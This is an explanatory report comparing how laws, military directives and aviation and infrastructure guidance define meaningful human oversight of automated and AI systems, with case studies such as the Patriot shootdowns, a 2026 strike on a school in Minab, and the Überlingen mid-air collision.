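McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says how to provide a competent, trained and authorised overseer, how to enforce the requirement, or who exactly the person is. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, since the Act provides for fines on deployers that breach Article 26, but the rest is fair. Article 26 sets no maximum caseload, minimum reading time or catch rate. A bank that expects a clerk to handle 300 files an hour has arguably failed to provide the "necessary support", but a regulator would have to base that argument on the article's general wording.

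### Dates and draft standards

These duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them. As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the rules for the uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. The requirements for machinery will be written into the EU's machinery rules instead.

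A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling other units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A bank could therefore install a 2027 scoring model in 2029 and remain outside Articles 14 and 26, possibly permanently. For older systems intended for public authorities, such as benefits tools, another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gives 2 August 2030 as the date by which providers and deployers must comply.

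Technical standards could make the requirements more specific. If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has recognised under the Act, regulators presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Future of Privacy Forum says that delays in writing these standards were one reason for the postponement.

Two drafts deal specifically with human oversight of AI systems. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes the first, prEN 18229-3, a European standard with terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector. The second, ISO/IEC 42105, is an international guide. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, lists it as a draft dated November 2025, with public comments open until 16 February 2026. Such guidance would not by itself give a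 provider the legal presumption.

### Britain removes most of the ban

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. This reform goes further than the Commission's proposal. An organisation that uses ordinary personal data can usually automate a significant decision without needing a contract, a specific law or the person's consent. The tighter limits remain mainly for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

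When an organisation makes a significant decision with "no meaningful human involvement", it must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

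The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take other relevant factors into account. They must also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

By this standard, the DWP employee who decides on a benefit advance can more plausibly be called meaningfully involved than the bank clerk. The employee does not see the model's risk score, so they cannot simply follow it and must reach their own decision. Hiding the score doesn't guarantee that the decision will be good.

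### Two American rules

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely than the European laws do. The California rules apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

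A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. They must also review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. If no human meets all these conditions, the business must notify people in advance, explain on request how the technology reached its result, and usually let them opt out.

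A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision. Employers also don't have to offer it for some hiring decisions if the technology works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, so a rejected job applicant may have no right to human review even in California.

California's rules list lending as a significant decision, but they do not cover most of the data in an ordinary personal loan application. The state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which regulates how financial institutions handle their customers' information. The rules may still cover a loan to a sole trader for business purposes. Federal credit law entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, but not to a human review.

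The other American rule, which covers federal agencies, is Memo M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The interests it protects include access to credit, employment and government services. Because the test depends on the role of the output, an employee's signature alone does not exempt a decision.

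For high-impact AI, an agency must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. A senior official can waive these practices in writing, for example if they would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. Under the memo, as under the AI Act, each organisation decides how closely the human should look.

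### The ten-second refusal

Applied to the loan, the rules give quite different answers. The table assumes that the lender uses only ordinary financial data.

| Rule | Does it cover the refusal? | Does the clerk's click matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, bank's decision | Yes, if no human had real influence | Yes, a genuine review would avoid the ban |
| GDPR Article 22, agency's score | Yes, if the bank draws strongly on the score | Only if clerks often depart from the score |
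| EU AI Act | From 2 December 2027, unless the system is older and unchanged | No, the scoring system is high-risk anyway |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, if there was no meaningful human involvement | Yes, a genuine review removes the special safeguards |
| California's regulations | Usually not, because of the exemption for financial data | It would probably fail the test if the rules applied |
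| Memo M-25-21 | Only if a federal agency is the lender | No, if the score is a principal basis for the decision |

In the EU, a data protection authority would probably regard the click as a token gesture. The clerk has the authority to change the decision, but ten seconds is too little time to consider an applicant's income, debts and explanation. The bank would then need an exception, which it might fail to justify because it already has a clerk who could have decided. Without one, the refusal would be unlawful. In Britain, the click probably wouldn't count as human review either, but the refusal would still be lawful, and the applicant could ask for a person to review it properly.

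None of these rules sets a minimum time, and ten seconds can be enough. If the bank lends only to adults and the application gives the applicant's age as sixteen, the clerk doesn't need longer. A regulator would also want to know what was on the clerk's screen, how the clerk handled less obvious cases, and whether anything happened to clerks who disagreed with the software.

Now suppose the clerk spends ten minutes on the file, checks the income and debts, and still refuses the loan. The bank's decision is no longer solely automated under Article 22, and the special British safeguards no longer apply. The applicant therefore cannot demand another human review under these provisions, on the assumption that the clerk's review was sufficient. The agency's score might still count as an automated decision if the bank's clerks follow low scores almost every time. The duties under the AI Act and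 the American memo would stay the same, because they depend on what the system is used for or what role its output plays.

This gives a bank in Britain or the EU a reason to make its clerks' involvement look as substantial as possible. The bank could give them more time and better information, or add a tick box that reads "I have considered all relevant factors". Both leave a record of human involvement, and the tick box costs much less, but only the extra time and information are likely to help the applicant.

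## Who must decide before a weapon is used?

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so armed forces mostly set their own thresholds for human oversight of weapons. The best-known policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It allows weapons that choose their own targets, although people often think it requires a human to approve every target. Some of these weapons need approval from senior officials before they enter service.

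### Three classes of weapon

Suppose an officer sends armed drones against a column of enemy tanks. The directive classifies the drones by who selects the targets once the drones are active.

| Class | In the example | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The officer picks the tanks, and the drones attack only those | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The drones pick the tanks, and the officer can stop the attack | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
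| Autonomous without supervision | The drones pick the tanks, and nobody is in a position to stop them | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

The officer is in the loop in the first row, on the loop in the second and out of it in the third. (Officially, supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones.)

A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided that the operator decides what to attack. The operator may select a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a general type, such as every tank of a certain model. Semi-autonomous weapons also include missiles that lock on after launch, where the crew relies on tactics to make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets they selected.

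In the field, it can be unclear whether a human or the weapon chose the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt them one by one, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group that a human selected or are now choosing targets themselves.

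The same drone can also belong to different classes. The Altius, made by the US company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The directive addresses this partly through rules based on intended use. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior review unless an exemption applies. Commanders must get approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that would require review.

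### What senior officials approve

All these weapons, exempt or not, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define this phrase, but it sets related requirements. The military must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input.

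An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A version with substantially different software, targets or operating environments needs a new review.

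These officials approve a type of weapon and a way of using it. They do not examine individual targets such as the officer's tanks, so their review is more like classifying a system under the AI Act than like a clerk's check of a loan application.

Operator-supervised weapons don't need this review if they defend a staffed base, or a crewed vehicle or ship, against attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle. A similar exemption covers the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles and vessels. In both cases, the weapon may select only materiel, such as incoming missiles, and not people.

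The exemption allows the ship's defences to fire without a person's approval because there may be too little time to approve each interception. Suppose twenty missiles, each travelling at 300 metres a second, appear on radar together 20 kilometres away. They will arrive in about 67 seconds, which leaves an operator just over three seconds to approve each interception in turn. Even under the exemption, the operator must be able to stop the defences before they do unacceptable damage.

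The directive also doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones, or software that is not part of a weapon system. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. LawAI, a research institute, lists a policy on autonomous-weapon waivers among the notable provisions of the previous year's defence law.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about them, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Just Security found no reports that the US military fields fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also no direct denial from the department.

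### Has the directive changed?

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 version, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but there seems to have been no public sign of a revision by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the revision without announcing it. Either way, the 2023 text is the latest version that outsiders can rely on.

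Officials sometimes describe the existing policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That can be true only in the loose sense that a person activates the weapon, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

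### The defence bill for 2027

Members of Congress have tried to put the human-judgment requirement into law, which would make it harder for a president or defence secretary to drop. In May and June 2026, five senators introduced bills on military AI, according to Just Security. One of the bills, Senator Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (2026), would set requirements for human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee included substantial parts of it, and most of a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy.

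According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft repeated the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added more specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The draft would also have made the senior review a legal requirement and created a central record of failures and near misses.

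Like the oversight requirements in the AI Act, these mostly specify what operators must be able to do. A weapon could satisfy them even if one operator supervised fifty drones and never intervened. The draft also relied heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The committee's draft did set one firm limit by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it did not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets.

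It is less clear whether these provisions survived. The House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. That text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships in its parts on procurement and research. No section heading in those two parts mentions human judgment, but the bill has nine divisions and the provisions could be elsewhere. The June draft was only a committee's proposal, so it can't be cited as law.

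### Does "appropriate" set a threshold?

Critics object that requiring "appropriate" judgment leaves unclear how much judgment is enough, and the Arms Control Association points out that the phrase has never had a clear definition. Suppose a drone selects a tank as its target and an officer has 20 seconds to stop it. The directive doesn't specify whether 20 seconds allows appropriate judgment, or whether it still would if the officer were watching ten drones.

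The text is no more definite on reliability. It requires the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" without stating a level. It does assign the under secretary for research to oversee research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Such thresholds were evidently considered worthwhile, but the text leaves others to develop them.

The US government has replied that the vagueness is intentional. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. A warship's anti-missile gun may need little supervision in an empty ocean but needs much more in a harbour with airliners overhead. A rule strict enough for the harbour could leave the ship defenceless at sea.

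Some critics have proposed a fixed minimum anyway. In a letter published by ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, Carson, Steinhauser and Beall asked Congress to require that a human operator approve each target, "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This would set a real threshold for the officer's drones, because it would rule out the versions in which the drones choose targets and the officer can only veto them. But without an exception, it would also rule out automatic defence against the twenty missiles. The condition about time and information is also about as open to interpretation as "appropriate", so a commander could argue that 20 seconds is enough.

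As with the design guides, the objections to a single rule for everything do not rule out a rule for each weapon. The three officials could, for example, approve the tank-hunting drones for missions of up to two hours, inside an area of ten square kilometres with no villages, with at most four drones for each operator. The directive already requires limits on time and area, so adding figures would not change it much. The reviewers may already do this, but the public has no way to know. The ban in the nuclear provision also suggests that a fixed rule is possible where lawmakers think no context would justify an exception.

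### Britain and NATO

British policy uses different words but has the same problem. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares different governments' wording. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's rulebook on dependable AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight". An earlier policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), commits to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

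Many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which 42 states endorsed in a joint statement in September 2025. It sounds stricter than the American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the British and American positions differ less than the wording suggests. Under the 2022 British policy, a human can be involved by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits in advance. An officer who draws a box on a map and lets the drones attack any tank inside it might therefore meet the British standard, provided that the box was suitable for the circumstances.

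In a paper for a 2019 NATO symposium, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher of the UK's defence research laboratory defined meaningful human control as the ability to make informed choices in time to influence a system enough to produce a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. This definition is easier to test than "appropriate". An evaluator could show officers a series of simulated attacks, some of them on civilian lorries, and measure whether the officers stop the attacks on lorries before the drones fire. Officers who need 40 seconds to recognise a lorry don't have control in this sense if the drones fire after 20.

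Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) that control extends beyond the moment of attack and usually involves several people. One person decides which targets a drone can recognise, another sets the boundaries of a mission, and an operator watches the attack. This describes how armed forces work more realistically than the idea of one person pressing a button. Dividing control this way also makes it harder to say who should have prevented a mistake, because each person can reasonably have relied on the others.

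### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people on board.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March when a Patriot battery classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, the aircraft's flight path matched the system's criteria, which were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. The battery sent a signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer, probably because its equipment was faulty. The crew of the battery had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

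A person was therefore in the loop, but had little chance of catching the error. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily check the track against wider information about the air war. Their training had covered recognising generic threats but not identifying false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

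The second shootdown, on 2 April, happened differently, according to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 directive. After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone made them ready. When the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as it could, because the officer had unintentionally removed the approval step that standby provided.

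The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in a 2005 report and found that the system was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. This design made sense for the heavy missile attacks that the Patriot's designers had expected. In Iraq, however, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

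When real threats are rare, a large share of even a very accurate system's alarms can be false. Suppose the Patriot had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would have produced about four false alarms in 41,000 flights, so almost a third of its 13 alarms would have been wrong. With 900 missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been wrong. The operators had trained for a war with many more missiles, in which trusting the system would have been much more reasonable.

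The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. It also blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace, so automation bias is at most part of the explanation. Even if the crew had trusted the Patriot less, they would have had only a minute to decide and no reliable way to identify the Tornado.

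A Patriot battery that defended troops against missiles today would probably be exempt from the directive's senior review. It would still have to meet the requirements for realistic testing, clear displays and training. What went wrong in 2003 had more to do with these than with whether a person pressed the button.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Early in the 2026 war with Iran, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab. NOTUS describes the strike as a mistake and says the school had been labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike became part of an argument about AI because the US military was using AI heavily in the same campaign. The military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to help orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours.

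This does not show that an AI system chose the school. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a more specific allegation from a Guardian article by a writer named Baker, who says Maven, Palantir's targeting software, targeted the school because of outdated information. The site had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, but no longer was by 2016. In Baker's view, some people failed to update a database and others "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

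Outdated data would be enough to explain the strike without any AI, because a human analyst using the same database could have put the school on the same list. To show that AI contributed, investigators would need to know whether Maven proposed the target, whether Claude had any part in it, and whether the speed of the process prevented a check that would otherwise have happened. None of this seems to be publicly established.

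It is also not publicly clear who approved the target in the strike on Minab, what they saw, or how long they had. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but the official was describing policy, not this strike.

Two figures about the campaign don't show how carefully anyone looked at the school. According to Small Wars Journal, The New Yorker found that a person needed four clicks in Maven to go from identifying a target to destroying it. That count describes the software in general, and a person could spend an hour on a target between two of the clicks. The campaign's 1,000 attacks in 24 hours average one every 86 seconds, but many officers can work at once, and staff may have prepared some targets weeks earlier.

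If Maven did propose the school and an officer approved it, the directive might have made no difference. A missile that flies to a building chosen by a person is at most semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, and the software that suggested the building is not obviously part of a weapon system. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, says that Congress's proposals would also require some governance of planning tools.

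Wider coverage would not necessarily have saved the school either. An officer who checked the label "military facility" against the same outdated database would have found that they matched. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to consult a different source, such as recent satellite images.

A threshold aimed at this mistake would limit the age of the evidence. For example, nobody could approve a strike on a building unless someone had confirmed its use within the past 30 days. The rule would apply whether an analyst or an AI system had proposed the target. The Senate committee's proposal to keep records of the data and logic behind each target would not prevent such a strike, but investigators could use the records to find out where the target came from and how old the information was.

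## What do the rules say when there is no time to ask a human?

A review point can prevent harm only if the reviewer has time to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the action takes effect before the harm occurs.

The collision-avoidance system on airliners, usually called TCAS, is a good example of this time test. It tracks nearby aircraft and commands the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. Suppose the pilots needed an air traffic controller's approval before they followed a command. The table uses times from a 2002 collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, which the German accident investigators reconstructed in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Only the five seconds for the controller's decision are invented.

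| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot tells the controller about the command | 23 | 23 |
| The controller understands the situation and decides | 5 | 28 |
| The controller speaks the instruction | 8 | 36 |
| The pilot reacts | 2 | 38 |
| The aircraft reaches the required rate of descent | 12 | 50 |

TCAS issued its commands about 35 seconds before the collision, so the approval would have come 15 seconds too late. Part of the delay was bad luck, because the pilot was briefly alone at the controls and the radio frequency was busy. If the pilot had reported the command in five seconds, the approval would have taken 32 seconds in total.

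That would pass the test but leave only three seconds at the full descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute, enough to descend 75 feet. A pilot who obeys TCAS without asking needs 14 seconds and has 21 left, enough to descend 525 feet. The test therefore needs to include extra time for the action to work.

The designer also has to plan for the shortest likely warning, not the average one. According to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, TCAS commands usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. The warning is shorter at low altitude, and a sudden manoeuvre can make it much shorter. With 15 seconds' warning, even a pilot who obeys at once has only about one second left at the full rate.

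If a review point fails the test, the designer may be able to give people more time. The system can warn them earlier, though this causes more false alarms, or the machine can wait in a safe state until somebody responds. Waiting is often possible for a pump but not for an airliner, which can't stop in mid-air. If neither option works, people have to decide in advance what the machine may do, as they do for the ship defences that the Pentagon exempts from senior review.

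### Power stations and water works

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the main international advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical systems such as power grids and waterworks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the work, with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The advice is voluntary.

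The agencies advise that large language models "almost certainly" should not make decisions about the physical safety of people and property in these settings. Their main reason is that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. A language model can also mislead operators by inventing a plausible but false answer. The agencies add that these models usually have some built-in randomness, so the same question can produce different answers, and that it is hard to trace how a model reached a decision. AI systems in general may also be too slow for the strict timing that some control equipment needs.

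More reliable models would weaken the first reason, but an operator would still have to explain to an auditor why the model opened a valve. False answers can also cause harm when a human makes the final decision. For example, an engineer may overfill a tank because a model wrongly reported that it was half empty.

How much human review is practical depends on whether the AI system gives advice or controls equipment. In a fictional example in the guidance, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days in advance. Engineers have weeks to check each prediction and can put it through the plant's usual process for approving changes, so this review point easily passes the time test.

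When a system controls equipment directly, however, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". CISA and its partners therefore want operators to limit AI control without a human in the loop. If an AI system is changing the control logic itself, operators should add points at which a person steps in. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the state of the plant can trigger this intervention. A water company might let the AI system vary a pump's speed but require an engineer's approval if the pressure passes a limit or a second gauge disagrees with the first. The second gauge helps because an engineer who sees only the AI system's own readings will probably repeat its mistake.

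Under the section on oversight, operators should also list their AI components and everything that depends on them, log inputs and outputs, and define safe operating limits. They should know how often the system raises false alarms compared with how often real faults occur.

The section on failsafes covers failures of the AI system itself. The plant should keep its critical operations running, and its safety and emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. Elsewhere, the agencies ask operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional systems. Manual control is another fallback, but it works only if staff can still operate the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that staff may lose this skill.

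The agencies let operators set almost all the numbers. They do not specify which operations are critical, how badly an AI system must perform before the plant stops using it, or how many seconds an engineer needs at an intervention point. The generator example includes targets for cutting downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent, but it requires only that false alarms be "rare".

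The agencies could still have asked each operator to measure how long its staff take to respond and compare that with how long a fault takes to cause damage. Without that comparison, an operator can follow the advice and add an intervention point that nobody can use in time.

### How much authority does the pilot keep?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides whether aircraft in Europe are safe to fly. In a March 2024 concept paper, it sorted AI systems into levels by how much authority the human user keeps. Authority means the ability of the human or the system to make decisions without the other's approval.

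| Level | Example of the system's role | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Organises information for the pilot | Full |
| 1B | Suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes | Full |
| 2A | Lands the aircraft while the pilot monitors and can abandon the landing | Full |
| 2B | Acts as a virtual co-pilot that takes some decisions itself | Partial |
| 3A | Flies a drone in a fleet, which an operator can stop after an alert | Limited |
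| 3B | Operates with no user involved | None |

EASA's scheme builds on the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described, from gathering information to acting on it. An EASA level stays fixed, unlike the variable autonomy that the UK Ministry of Defence favours. It reflects the most that the system can do, even if the pilot rarely uses that capability.

The biggest change for the user comes between levels 2B and 3A. At level 2, the user can intervene in every action the system takes. At level 3A, the user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions when safety requires it. Human involvement then depends on something detecting the problem and raising the alert. This has the same weakness as a confidence cutoff, since a drone flying the wrong way with high confidence may not alert anybody.

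The level definitions describe what the user may do but set no minimum time for doing it. A pilot who can abandon an automatic landing has full authority at level 2A, even if a fault appears two seconds before touchdown. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledged the general problem and warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

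The 2024 paper also limits where machine learning can be used. At first, EASA will accept it only in parts of a system below the highest levels of safety criticality, so a manufacturer can't put a learned model in charge of the most critical functions even if the pilot can override it. This limit is much firmer than anything in the guidance for industrial plants, although EASA intends to revisit it as it gains experience.

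The concept paper is not law, but EASA published its first proposal for binding AI rules in November 2025. EASA says the rules respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and should maintain the current level of safety. They cover systems that assist people (level 1) or work with them (level 2). Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

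Guidance for Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which covers operations where the user is far away or absent, and took comments until 12 August. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), one option in the draft is "delegated oversight", in which a separate system imitates a watchful human. The draft reportedly treats this as a way to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act.

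A second machine could react in time when a person couldn't. But Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee, so EASA would have to explain how supervision by a machine meets that requirement. The best argument may be that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they decide what the supervising system must prevent. That would be control in advance, like the limits on a weapon's time and area of operation, but nobody could correct a mistake in the supervisor's rules during the flight.

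### Pulling up at the last moment

Fighter jets already carry a system that acts without human approval. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. These crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 deaths, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses to them.

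The laboratory developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with Lockheed Martin and NASA. The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground. If a crash is about to happen, it takes over and pulls the aircraft up. The pilot doesn't have to act but can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

AFRL describes Auto GCAS as starting its recovery "at the last instant". Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, lists as one of the requirements that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. This timing keeps the pilot in charge for as long as possible and allows deliberate low flying without constant interference. By the time Auto GCAS acts, asking for approval would use up the seconds the aircraft needs to recover.

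Sometimes nobody can answer a request for approval. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Requesting approval earlier would not have helped once the trainee was unconscious.

AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. The numbers come from the developers, and a few of the pilots might have pulled up on their own a moment later. But because the system waits until the last instant to act, probably few of the counted saves would have ended safely without it.

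The saves are good evidence for letting the system act without approval, but they don't show how often pilots used the override or whether they were right to use it. An override could save an aircraft if the terrain map were wrong, but a disoriented pilot could also use it to cancel a manoeuvre that would have saved their life.

### The collision over Überlingen

The rule for airliners' collision-avoidance commands gives people less freedom. It goes back to the night of 1 July 2002, when a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths.

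One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. The controller was also handling a third aircraft and covering two workstations because a colleague had gone to rest. Managers had tolerated such breaks for years. Because of maintenance work, the radar screen was not displaying conflict warnings. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

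Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend, according to the BFU report. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the command to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev kept descending, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

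The controller did not know about either command. TCAS did not send its commands to the ground, and the controller missed the Boeing's radio report. While the Tupolev's crew were deciding what to do, the controller repeated the instruction to descend and told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was approaching from the left.

Each aircraft had descended 1,110 feet by the time they collided. If either had stayed level while the other descended as it did, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. The crash happened because the Boeing's crew followed the machine's instructions while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's. It might have been prevented if both crews had followed the same source, whether the machine or the controller.

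The Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller, because their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes of the accident, along with the staffing in Zurich.

### Why pilots must obey the machine

Three months after the crash, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS commands regardless of what a controller says. Europe now has such a rule, which Britain has kept. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow a command immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

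A threshold can forbid human intervention as well as require it. Pilots must follow the air traffic controller until TCAS, the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, issues a command. They must then disregard the controller's instruction and follow the command, and may use their own judgement only if the command itself is dangerous.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe who moves the controls and can be a poor guide to who decides. By Baum and Laux's causal test, an airline pilot is in the loop because the aircraft will not climb unless the pilot acts, while a fighter pilot with Auto GCAS is only on the loop. Yet the fighter pilot may cancel the automatic manoeuvre for any reason, while the airline pilot usually has to carry out the manoeuvre its system calls for.

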